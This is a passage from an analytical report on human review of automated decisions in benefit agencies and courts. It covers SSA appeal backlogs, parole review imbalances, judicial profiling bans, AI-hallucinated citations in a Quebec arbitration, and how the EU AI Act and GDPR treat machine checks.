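| April 2026 | 357,771 | 266 days |

Between the last two rows, the queue grew by 27% while the average wait fell. This is possible because the average covers only finished cases, so it partly reflects how long the queue was when those claimants joined it. The budget forecast 495,000 new hearing requests and 425,000 completed hearings in the 2026 fiscal year, which would leave 349,000 cases waiting. At that pace, the queue would equal about ten months of work, up from eight and a half the year before.

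The latest official figures are still favourable. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news summary of the agency's October announcement, reports that the average hearing wait for the year was 72 days shorter than in 2024, which puts it at roughly 270 days. But Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, quoted in Advisor Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*, worries that the agency's head is choosing his numbers selectively. She also finds such large gains hard to believe after deep staff cuts.

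Advocator attributes the longer queue mainly to cases arriving from earlier stages, especially reconsideration. The SSA had planned to complete 712,000 reconsiderations in the 2026 fiscal year, up from 605,000. An agency that automates only its first decisions should expect the same effect on a larger scale, because it will issue refusals faster and the people who contest them will wait for a judge. Chronicle Legal, which compiles SSA data, counts 1,106 judges at the agency in the 2025 fiscal year, 80 fewer than the year before.

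Courts that use decision support to speed up judges could have the same problem. Each judge at the Shenzhen court handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, up by 249, according to the court's own figures reported in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026). If the same share of losing parties appeal, appeal judges will have about 50% more work too.

A machine check can also create a queue. The SSA reviews some judges' decisions in claimants' favour before paying benefits. *Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable Hearing Decisions* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2017) found that reviewers took an average of 34 days to confirm a decision in 2015, up from 19 in 2011. In 2012 the number of reviews rose by 90% without a similar rise in staff. For cases sent back to a judge, the time reviewers took for their part of the work rose from 102 days to 240. Software that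 flags more cases than reviewers can read will cause similar delays, including for people whose decisions were right.

### Which decisions the agency checks

The share of its decisions that the SSA reviews varies widely, depending on who made them and whether the claimant won. By law, it reviews at least half of the state offices' disability allowances. It reviewed only 1.6% of the judges' favourable decisions in each of fiscal years 2014 (4,768 of 299,796) and 2015 (4,539 of 289,807). It has no comparable duty to review refusals.

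The agency picked the judges' decisions at random, and reviewers confirmed about four in five. Of the 3,692 cases reviewed in the 2011 fiscal year, 190 (about 5%) ended in a denial or dismissal. At that rate, reviewing all 446,367 favourable decisions that year would have led to about 23,000 denials or dismissals, so the actual reviews found fewer than one in a hundred of them. The inspector general recommended that the agency consider reviewing more decisions and focusing on those most likely to end in a denial or dismissal.

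The Social Security Administration automated its selection of state decisions for review in February 1991, according to *Social Security*, a page by GAO, Congress's audit office. Software has therefore been choosing which human decisions to review for over thirty years.

In the 2024 fiscal year, reviewers returned about 14,700 state decisions for correction, and some 5,700 became refusals. The agency expects only about 3,200 of those refusals to stand after all appeals, so nearly half of the people refused after review should eventually win. Some will have new evidence, but others were probably entitled to benefits all along, and the review delayed their benefits by months or years.

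The Social Security Administration estimates that these reviews save $919 million in lifetime benefits, or about $12 for every dollar they cost, including the cost of appeals. The inspector general estimated that the random reviews of judges' decisions saved $4 to $5 per dollar. The ratios come from different years and different levels of decision, so they don't show that targeting caused the difference.

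If reviews are judged by how much benefit spending they save, checking refusals can never show a gain, because correcting a wrong refusal raises spending. Yet a wrong refusal costs the claimant about as much as a wrong allowance costs the public.

Software already selects some refusals for review too, and a Social Security Administration data page describes its use on claims from all 50 states. But targeted reviews of refusals are discretionary under instructions from the Social Security Administration (2025), and their number varies from office to office. Better software would not remove the imbalance, because it comes from the law and the accounting.

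### Selection by complaint

Since the SSA doesn't have to check refusals, it relies mostly on claimants to contest them. The cost of appealing is supposed to discourage weak cases, because people know things about their own cases that a court doesn't. But Laqueur and Copus think that filing fees in American appeal courts are almost certainly too low to do this, and that paperwork and delay waste everyone's time.

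In the federal courts of appeals, staff attorneys rather than judges often assess the appeals of people without a lawyer. Having a lawyer can therefore affect who reads a person's appeal, as well as whether they file one.

The number of people who contest a decision varies widely. The figure for judges' refusals is an older national average from an SSA Office of the Inspector General audit of judges who allowed few claims.

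| Decision | Share contested | Result when contested |
|---|---|---|
| First refusal of disability insurance (2020 applicants) | 52% | 12.7% allowed |
| Refusal of adult SSI at reconsideration (2020 applicants) | 73% | 37.9% of decided appeals allowed |
| SSA judge's refusal | 67% | 19% sent back, 2% reversed |
| Michigan unemployment fraud finding | About 7% | Not comparable |

Michigan's agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, so its low appeal rate does not show that its decisions were better. A more likely explanation is that people who stopped claiming unemployment benefits a year ago are not expecting a letter, as applicants for a disability pension are. Review on request should therefore work better when software refuses an application than when it imposes a debt or penalty on someone who did not ask for a decision.

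Even in the disability system, about 370,000 of the workers who applied in 2020 and were refused did not ask for reconsideration. If one in ten of them was entitled to benefits, that would be 37,000 people, far more than the 5,700 whose favourable decisions the 2024 reviews overturned. The true figure could be much lower or higher. To find out, the agency would have to make fresh decisions on a random sample of uncontested refusals.

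### Parole in California

California's parole system has a similar imbalance, but with years in prison at stake. In 2019 the parole board scheduled 6,061 hearings, which led to 1,184 grants. Staff in the governor's office told Bell and colleagues that year that they review every grant but only a small fraction of denials because of limited resources. The governor can reverse a grant in a murder case and can ask the board to change its decision in other cases.

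A prisoner the board refuses has much weaker protection. He can ask the board's own review unit or a court to look at the decision, but has no right to an appointed lawyer for this. A court can overturn the denial only if there is "no modicum" of evidence that he is currently dangerous. Otherwise he usually waits for his next hearing, which the board sets three to fifteen years later.

An invented board with 4,000 hearings shows which mistakes this arrangement will find.

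| Type of case | Hearings | Granted | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (board grants 10%) | 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 |
| Even (board grants 50%) | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Strong (board grants 90%) | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Total | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 parole grants and a random 5% of the denials (150 files). They will see the files of all 300 prisoners who were lucky to get parole with a weak case, but only about two or three of the 50 who were unlucky to be refused with a strong one.

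A machine check could correct this by ranking the denials by outlier score. The 50 unlucky prisoners would then come first, and reviewers could reach all of them by reading 50 files instead of 150. They could spend the time saved on denials in evenly balanced cases, where the result depended most on which commissioner the prisoner drew.

But the same software can worsen the imbalance if it ranks grants and denials together. With a threshold of 0.8, it would flag 300 grants and only 50 denials. The score treats both alike, but this board refuses most people, so there are many more weak cases in which a grant can be an outlier. Reviewers who had time for 100 of these flagged decisions would read about 86 grants and 14 denials.

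Training the software on past corrections would be even worse. If reviewers reversed a fifth of the outlier decisions they saw, they would reverse 60 grants and perhaps one denial. Software trained on those reversals would treat denials as almost never wrong, even though hardly anyone had checked them. This can happen even if the board has no racial or other bias against particular prisoners, because the skew comes from which decisions reviewers chose to read.

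The usefulness of the flags also depends on who receives them. Bell and colleagues suggest sending them to the board's review unit, the governor's office or lawyers who bring appeals. Lawyers could use the flags to find prisoners who need help, but courts will usually uphold an outlier denial because there is nearly always some evidence of danger. The board's own unit is a better recipient because it can act before the denial becomes final, but one board might use the flags to reverse hundreds of denials and another only a handful.

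### Speed against the burden of contesting

A machine check can find people who would never have complained, but it can't shorten the wait for a first decision. The best argument for letting software decide is that it could shorten that wait. In the 2025 fiscal year, a first disability decision took an average of 226 days, reconsideration 241 and a hearing 285. At that pace, someone who went through all three would have waited about 750 days, not counting the time between stages. If software made the first decision in a day, almost everyone would save more than seven months. Even a claimant whom the software wrongly refused would reach a judge sooner, if she appealed and the queue for hearings didn't grow.

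Software can also grant benefits to people who never apply. If 10,000 pensioners in a city are entitled to a heating allowance for people with low incomes, perhaps only 6,000 will apply. A city that already holds reliable records of age and income could pay nearly all 10,000 without a form. This would help people who don't know about the allowance or can't manage the paperwork, who are probably also among the least likely to appeal a refusal. Disability benefits are harder to grant this way because the agency seldom has the medical evidence until someone makes a claim.

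But a mistaken payment can become a debt. In one case in the inspector general's audit, an SSA attorney approved a 34-year-old man's claim in 2010. Reviewers sent the case back, and a judge denied the claim in February 2012, but the agency kept paying him until the auditors noticed in 2015. It had paid him more than $90,200 over five years, and it recorded an overpayment against him. The mistake came from communication between offices rather than from software, but automatic payments could produce many such debts at once. The access argument is much stronger if the agency bears the cost of its mistakes.

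The cost argument for automation is weakest when software is used to demand money from people. When investigations take staff time, an agency can pursue only a limited number of people. Robodebt removed that limit by leaving recipients to find the pay records. Suppose an officer needs two hours to get the records that would settle a case, and the recipient needs ten hours to find old payslips and argue with a call centre. If automation shifts the task to the recipient, the department's accounts will show higher productivity, although the total work has increased by eight hours.

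A refusal falls between these cases, because a quick one helps applicants who can contest it but harms those who take it as final. The agency could have software approve only the clear cases and leave the rest to examiners. Among people who applied for disability benefits in 2020 and received a medical decision, about a third were approved at the first stage. If software could safely make half of those approvals, examiners would have about a sixth fewer cases and could decide the rest sooner or more carefully.

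## Who answers for a wrong decision

If an administrative law judge wrongly refuses the warehouse worker's claim, the judge's name is on the decision, and the reasons should show where the judge went wrong. If software refuses it, the fault may lie with the officials who bought the software, the company that built it or the reviewer who let the refusal stand. Answering for a mistake can mean explaining it, correcting it, paying for the harm or facing discipline, and a different person may have to do each of these.

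### Ignored flags and missing flags

When software checks a person's decision, that person still gives the reasons and remains responsible for the result. But the software also records what the person saw before signing. Suppose it flags the contradiction about the worker's use of her hands, the judge dismisses the flag, and a court later finds the same contradiction. Because the flag is on record, the judge looks careless for what would otherwise have seemed an ordinary oversight.

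That impression could be unfair. In the earlier invented example, 90 of the 150 flags were false, so someone who dismissed a flag without knowing anything else would be right three times in five. Fault should depend on whether the judge read the two passages and had a reason to think them consistent. A one-line note written at the time would show this. But the note has to be quick to write, or staff will change sound drafts to avoid writing one.

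A judge also can't treat an unflagged draft as correct. In the same example, 40 of the 850 unflagged decisions were wrong, or about one in 21, compared with one in ten before the check. But managers share the blame for the mistakes that get through if they cut the time for reading files because software now checks the drafts.

Whoever writes an automated check should answer for its mistakes, along with the people who use it. The SSA holds Insight's users responsible for the accuracy of its output, yet at the time of the 2019 audit the agency's policy office had not reviewed the flags. A writer who changes a sound draft because of a mistaken flag has made an error, but the same flag may have misled many other writers, and only the office that wrote the check can correct it for all of them.

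### The moral crumple zone

Under human review, the reviewer may take the blame for a system they had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's core melted. Managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident. Newspapers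 nevertheless blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the focus on those mistakes hid the roles of designers, managers and regulators.

The MiDAS case in Michigan fits this account only partly. The software's makers tried to shift the blame onto the examiners, but the court recognized that the logic trees had left the examiners no real choice.

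Claimants absorbed most of the damage in Michigan. Elish applies the idea to users of automated systems as well as operators, and a claimant who has to answer an online questionnaire is a kind of user. The agency treated an unopened message as evidence of fraud, and so blamed claimants for a failure of its own notice system. Review on request makes it easy to blame the claimant, because an agency can always point out that the person had a chance to object.

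Senior officials can also be blamed, as in Robodebt, where the Royal Commission found fault with those who had misled the Ombudsman. But the Commission reported in 2023, seven years after the online launch, and it had powers to obtain internal documents. A claimant who appeals is much less likely to find out who made the underlying mistake.

A reviewer's responsibility should depend on what the agency gave them to work with. It's fair to hold reviewers responsible for missing an error if they had the whole file, enough time and the authority to disagree, but not if they had four minutes and a summary, even if the agency's rules call them the final decision-maker.

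### Measuring judges

Some mistakes show up only when judges are compared, and nobody can answer for a mistake that goes unnoticed. In the SSA office where one judge allowed 91% of claims and another 21%, a claimant who drew the stricter judge could not tell from the decision how much the draw mattered. Hong could estimate how much parole depends on the commissioner only because the transcripts named the commissioners. The main argument for measuring judges individually is that unequal treatment stays hidden without the figures.

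The argument against it is that whoever holds the figures can use them to influence decisions. Before 1946, US agencies rated the officials who heard cases against them, and the ratings determined the officials' pay and promotion. Frye (2012), in *House Ways and Means Subcommittee on Social Security Hearing*, reports that critics called the officials "mere tools" of the agency. Congress responded with the Administrative Procedure Act, which gave a separate civil service body much of the control over the officials' pay, promotion and tenure.

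Frye was president of the association that represented about 1,400 SSA judges, and in his statement to Congress he objected mainly to counting decisions. The agency wanted each judge to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year and spend no more than two and a half hours on a case. Its own 1994 study had estimated three to seven hours per case and 25 to 55 cases a month, or 300 to 660 a year. Frye argued that such targets force judges to decide without reading all the evidence, and that faster judges tend to allow more claims. One chief judge told the association that when judges have to cut corners, granting a case is the easiest thing to do.

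The association had an interest in lighter workloads, and Frye gives no survey to support his claim that most judges who met the target could not review all the evidence. But a target that doesn't mention outcomes can still influence them if one outcome takes longer to justify, and that is plausible here because staff lawyers had eight hours just to draft a denial.

The judges had also objected to quality monitoring. In the early 1980s, the SSA reviewed the favourable decisions of judges who allowed many claims, with the stated aim of improving accuracy. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a federal court found that the agency was so preoccupied with allowance rates that judges could reasonably feel pressure to allow fewer claims. The court held that this violated the spirit of the Administrative Procedure Act, but made no order because the agency had since changed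 the programme. Even if the reviews found errors, they gave every judge a reason to be stricter, because judges who refused too many claims faced no similar scrutiny.

These objections are much weaker against a rule check like Insight, because judicial independence protects a judge's freedom to weigh conflicting evidence, not to apply the wrong age rule. Checking judges' allowance rates is harder to defend. If the two judges in the same office hear similar claims, they can't both be applying the same standard, but the figures don't show which of them is wrong. A manager who presses both towards the average may therefore make the better judge's decisions worse.

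It also matters who sees the figures. A judge who learns privately that she refuses far more claims than her colleagues can reread some of her decisions and change nothing if she still thinks they were right. If the person who decides on her promotion has the same figures, she has a reason to change her decisions whatever she thinks of them.

### France's ban on profiling judges

France has made much of this measurement a crime. Article 33 of its justice reform law of 23 March 2019 prohibits reusing the identity data of judges or court registry staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The ban applies to the ordinary and administrative courts, and it covers work that results in such a comparison even if that was not its purpose.

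The law still allows other statistics about judgments. A researcher can calculate how often a court grants a certain kind of claim, or predict the result from the facts. Laqueur and Copus's outlier score would probably be lawful, because the model leaves out the judge's identity and scores a decision rather than a person. It would probably be unlawful to add up the scores for each judge, or to compare French judges the way Hong compared parole commissioners.

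The ban followed a public dispute about such comparisons. In 2016 the French lawyer Michaël Benesty published figures showing large differences in how often individual administrative judges rejected challenges to deportation orders. Supporters of a ban feared that profiles of individual judges would be misleading and intrusive. Many French judgments come from panels whose deliberations are secret, so a figure attached to one judge's name may reflect the votes of two colleagues.

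The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the ban in March 2019. It accepted that profiling could expose judges to pressure and encourage litigants to choose their court strategically, and that both could distort how the courts work.

Critics reply that judges exercise public power and that the public should be able to find out whether they treat people equally. Experienced lawyers also learn from practice which judges are strict. The ban can't remove that knowledge, so it mainly disadvantages people without such a lawyer. The argument about panels is a good reason to distrust some figures, but not those for judges who sit alone.

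The risk of pressure on judges is the better argument for the ban, but that risk is greatest from people with power over a judge's career. French law generally defines "reuse" as using public information for a purpose other than the public task for which an authority produced it. The ban may therefore restrict universities and companies more than the authorities that manage the courts, even though a university can't deny a judge promotion.

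### Whose reasons are they?

Judges answer for their decisions mainly by giving reasons. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Superior Court of Québec considered reasons that AI had apparently helped to write. A care home had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body, and an arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice of disagreement came years after the 90-day limit. His award cited judgments and legal writings that do not exist, and the losing side argued that he had delegated part of the decision to generative AI.

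A Quebec court can't set aside an arbitrator's award merely because it is wrong in law. The judge, Martin Sheehan, rejected the argument that the time limit was contrary to public policy, since the Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement. He still annulled the award because of how the arbitrator reached it, though the result may well have been right. According to the law firm BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), he found that the invented decisions were central to the arbitrator's reasoning and that the arbitrator had effectively handed his authority to an AI tool. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that Sheehan gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

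The arbitrator was not in a moral crumple zone, because he could have looked up the cases and nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone made him use AI. But his mistake also hurt the parties, who had to begin again more than eight months after the award.

Some of Sheehan's reasoning is specific to arbitration. The parties had to choose their arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to that person's own judgment, whereas a disability claimant doesn't choose her examiner. Sheehan also reasons that people often find out their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it, and this applies to anyone who decides cases. Someone who has a language model write the justification skips that test, because the model can produce a fluent argument for either side.

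Decision-makers have long had help preparing their reasons. Sheehan accepted the use of clerks and research assistants as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the drafting. SSA judges routinely edit and sign decisions that staff have drafted. A judge who checks every step of a model's draft against the file has arguably done more of the reasoning than one who signs a colleague's draft after a quick look.

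The lawyer Blake (2026) takes a stricter view in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*. Blake cites two of the risks that Sheehan listed: invented references and programmed logic too rigid for decisions that require discretion. Invented references are a good reason for caution. The concern about rigid logic applies more to MiDAS than to a language model, whose answer to a close question may change from one run to the next.

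When software decides alone, nobody tests a first impression by writing out reasons, but reasons are still useful to the parties. Sheehan quotes the Supreme Court of Canada's observation in *Baker* (1999) that reasons show the parties that the decider examined the relevant considerations, and help them if they appeal. Simple software can serve some of these purposes well. If a Robodebt letter had explained the income averaging, a woman who had earned nothing for half the year would have seen the mistake at once.

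Such a statement is useful because it describes the calculation that produced the debt. A language model asked to explain the debt afterwards might write something more persuasive but with little connection to the calculation. People also give reasons that don't match their decisions, as a few federal judges did in the war-crimes experiment. But a court can question an official about how they decided, while a company may refuse to disclose how its software works, as Sheehan also mentions.

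A person's signature under the software's reasons doesn't solve this by itself, as Michigan's examiners showed. A reasonable test is whether the person who signs could defend the result from the file, without referring to the software's reasons. If not, the reasons came from the software and the person only passed them on. Whether people have a legal right to an explanation is a separate question.

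### Where courts drew the line in 2026

Quebec's judges soon faced the same problem as the arbitrator. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited case law that did not exist, which raised the possibility that the judge had used generative AI. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the episode made the courts' work on rules more urgent.

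On 31 August, four chief judges of Quebec's courts signed the *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, joint guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. The guidelines cover the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts. In their announcement, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the chief judges call judging a profoundly human act that generative AI cannot perform, even in part.

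Under the guidelines, a judge is fully responsible for the reasoning, the facts and the citations, and can't attribute any error to the tool. Judges should not use generative AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate reasons. They may consider using it to organise facts they have already identified, to summarise testimony in purely descriptive terms, or to find information in a particular document. They must then check the output against the source. The guidelines are recommendations and set no penalties.

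An optional checklist asks whether the judge formed a view before consulting the tool. This is a sensible guard against automation bias.

The line between describing evidence and judging it is harder to apply. The guidelines let a tool report what a witness said but leave it to the judge to decide what is relevant. But a two-page summary of a day's testimony has to omit most of it, and choosing what to omit requires some idea of relevance. A judge who checks each sentence of the summary against the transcript will find false statements but may not notice what is missing.

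The guidelines also discourage machine checks. Judges should not give a generative AI tool their draft judgments, even to correct the language, and the checklist advises against asking it to assess consistency. Confidentiality is one reason, because the courts have no approved, secure tool. The guidelines leave room for specialised tools in future, and in the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 volunteer judges tested AI agents between December 2025 and March 2026. Until the courts approve such a tool, Quebec is protecting its judges' responsibility partly by advising them not to use AI to find mistakes in their drafts.

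Another gap is that the guidelines concern use by judges, not clerks. A clerk's memo could bring a model's invented citation into a judgment without the judge knowing where it came from, and the judge would still have to answer for the mistake. Only three courts told Canadian Lawyer that they had rules for clerks (*How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*).

Making a judge answer for every error is fair if the judge is free not to use the tool. It would be less fair if a court required judges to use the tool, or gave them so many cases that they could not manage without it.

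China's chief justice, Zhang Jun, expressed a similar principle on 9 March 2026 in the Supreme People's Court's annual work report to the national legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). He said that the courts would develop AI for trials steadily and prudently, that AI must keep an "assistive" role, and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) calls this a red line, although the court's 2022 guidance had already limited AI to assisting judges.

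The same work report repeats the slogan that those who hear a case should decide it and those who decide should take responsibility. Yet it also reports that court leaders reviewed 14.163 million cases in 2025, equal to about 39% of the 36.2 million that Chinese courts concluded. A new national platform is meant to shift case management from supervision afterwards to warnings during a case. Zhu and Finder (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, note that review by senior leaders is a particular concern of Zhang's and that he distinguishes it from the administrative review that existed before the reforms.

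A Chinese judge could therefore end up in a moral crumple zone despite having the formal power to decide. Suppose a judge plans a lenient sentence, receives a deviation alert, discusses it with a court leader and imposes a harsher one. If the harsher sentence is wrong, the principle places responsibility on the judge, although the software and the leader both pushed the judge towards it. Zhang's statement could also give judges an argument for resisting a recommendation they think is wrong.

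The work report doesn't show how often either happens, because it has no figures for how many decisions changed after an alert or a leader's review. It shows that the authorities investigated and disciplined 995 local court staff in 2025 for abusing their judicial or enforcement powers, but not whether any judge was disciplined for following or ignoring an alert.

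## What the law requires of each design

A person can sign a decision that software effectively made, so any law on automated decisions needs a test of what the person contributed. The European Union's two main laws on the subject use different tests. The AI Act classifies software by its intended purpose, while the test in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is how an authority reached a particular decision. Both laws are stricter on software that decides first than on software that checks a person's decision.

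### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties for courts and agencies concern "high-risk" systems, which Annex III of the Act lists. The list includes software that public authorities use to assess whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes software that helps courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Other systems on the list predict reoffending or help examine asylum and visa applications. Authorities may use high-risk systems only if the systems meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

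Article 14 requires the provider, the company or agency that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Michigan's examiners would not have qualified, because they had to follow the logic trees. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and most of the bail judges who were free to override an algorithm made the results worse.

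Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list, because classification depends on what the software is for, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Software that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefits is high-risk even though the handler decides. Software that flags applications for a person to investigate for fraud, as the Dutch tax authority's model did, is also high-risk. The Commission reasons that a flag can itself delay or suspend a benefit.

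Some very harmful systems may fall outside the Act because they are too simple. The European Commission notes that not all automated decision-making counts as AI, since an AI system must infer from its input how to produce an output. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, and MiDAS followed fixed logic trees, so European versions of either might not count as AI systems. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply whether or not a system counts as AI.

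The high-risk rules for Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published. For systems intended for public authorities, the Commission's draft sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so a benefit agency could run an older system for years before the rules apply to it.

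From December 2027, some users of high-risk systems will also have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

The classification guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. In early December, the May draft still appeared to be the latest version.

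### The exception for checks on finished decisions

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet one of four conditions, two of which suit software that checks human decisions. Point (b) covers software that improves the result of a completed human activity. Point (c) covers software that detects patterns in decisions, or deviations from earlier patterns, provided it is not intended to replace or influence a finished human assessment "without proper human review". The Act's example is software that checks a teacher's grading for inconsistencies.

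The last phrase of point (c) allows a flag to lead to a different decision as long as a person properly reviews the case first. The European Commission interprets this narrowly. The original decision-maker must have finished every step of the assessment before the software compares the result with earlier decisions. The software may not work out criteria from those decisions and propose a new result. The reviewer must consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the flag, and the software should explain the discrepancy so that the reviewer can do this.

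The table gives some of the Commission's examples for benefit agencies and courts.

| What the software does | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports that the case handler must also review | Exempt |
| Looks for unusual patterns in completed eligibility checks | Exempt |
| Suggests precedents to a judge after analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
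| Drafts the reasons for a judgment | High-risk |
| Compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft does not address | Exempt |

The exempt checks come after a person has reached a view, and none proposes an answer. Exempting the medical summary is harder to justify because it comes before the decision, and a summary that leaves out a doctor's change of mind could determine the result. The Commission relies on the case handler to read the relevant parts of the reports, but a busy handler may read only the summary.

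Software that profiles people never qualifies for the exception. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The Commission describes a tool that compares recruitment decisions with earlier patterns. It could qualify under point (c), but loses the exception because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A tool that scored each judge's severity would probably lose it for the same reason. The AI Act would treat such a tool as high-risk but would not ban it, although French law might.

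Software can also profile the person whose case is being decided. Laqueur and Copus's parole model predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested, so it clearly evaluates the prisoner. It is less clear whether their outlier score is profiling, because it uses facts about a claimant to predict what judges would do. The Commission's example of a check on past eligibility decisions suggests that such a comparison need not be profiling. A court might disagree if the model drew conclusions about the claimant's health or honesty while making its prediction.

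Providers decide whether the exception applies. They must document their reasons before the system goes into use and register it in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. In July 2026, the European Union shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. It also extended an existing permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, so that it covers exempt systems. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency would need such data to test whether its flags missed one group's cases, as Bell and colleagues recommend.

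The exception gives agencies a reason to prefer machine checks. But an exempt system doesn't have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements, and the provider judges the risk before anyone knows how staff will respond to the system. "Proper human review" is supposed to stop staff from accepting every flag without checking it, but it depends on the agency's staffing and time limits, which the provider doesn't control.

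### Insight and a compulsory alert under European rules

If a European benefit agency ran software like Insight on its draft refusals, the entry for benefits would apply rather than the one for courts, because the European Commission does not count agencies with court-like functions as judicial authorities. Insight mainly compares decisions with rules, not with earlier decisions, so it fits point (b) better than point (c). The Commission lists software that flags errors or contradictions in finished human work as an example of point (b).

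However, the Commission also says that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or legal position. If Insight flags that a draft decision applies the wrong age rule to the warehouse worker, correcting it could turn her refusal into an allowance. On a strict reading, the software would qualify only if its flags never affected the result. A more sensible reading is that the software points out an error without proposing an outcome, and the judge changes the result. The Commission's example of a tool that compares a draft judgment with the file supports this reading, since an overlooked fact can change who wins. But that tool qualifies only if it does not materially influence the judge's findings of fact, so the Commission's draft leaves the question partly open.

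Insight is harder to exempt when it is used on appeal. The judge's decision is complete by then, but the analyst has not yet decided whether to recommend upholding it, and the flags help the analyst decide. The same software could therefore be exempt at the hearing stage and high-risk on appeal. A provider that sold it for both purposes would have to assess each use.

A compulsory deviation alert like Jiangsu's would almost certainly be high-risk. It predicts a sentence from earlier cases, which amounts to proposing a new assessment. It also reaches the judge before the judgment is final, and on some platforms a judge who wants to keep the draft judgment has to persuade a superior. The superior's approval would count as "proper human review" only if the superior examined the evidence as well as the alert. If the court used the alerts to appraise judges, the court would probably also be profiling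 them.

A European court could still use the alert as a high-risk system, but the judge would need to be genuinely able to disregard it. Requiring the judge to justify every departure from the alert would be hard to reconcile with that freedom. National guarantees of judicial independence might forbid the arrangement even so.

The court could qualify for the exception by running the comparison after the judge has finished, showing how similar cases differ, and having someone reread the whole file. The Recon Approach's list of nearest neighbours fits this fairly well. An outlier score of 0.95 on a refusal fits less clearly, because the reviewer learns from it that nearly all judges would have granted the claim.

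### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that the person has explicitly consented to, that are necessary for a contract, or that legislation authorises. In the first two cases, people can demand human intervention, give their views and contest the result. For the third, on which a benefit agency would normally rely, the GDPR requires only "suitable measures" to protect people and leaves the details to the legislation. German administrative law, for example, allows fully automated decisions only where a law permits them and the authority has no discretion or judgment to exercise.

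Decisions based on health data also require either the person's explicit consent or a legal basis in the substantial public interest. Fully automating a disability decision would therefore be harder to justify than automating a heating allowance based on age and income.

Police, prosecutors and criminal courts are mostly subject to a separate 2016 directive. Article 11 bans solely automated decisions with an adverse legal effect unless legislation authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Because the ban covers only adverse decisions, software that could only approve a prisoner's release would be easier to defend than software that could refuse it.

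A machine check normally falls outside Article 22 because a person has made the decision. With human review, it is harder to say how much a person must do before the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The Court of Justice considered a similar question in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a low score for a woman who had applied for a loan, and the bank refused her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores.

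The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but only SCHUFA knew how the score worked. The same reasoning could apply to a benefit agency whose reviewers confirm nearly everything, and even to a machine check if staff always change the decisions it flags.

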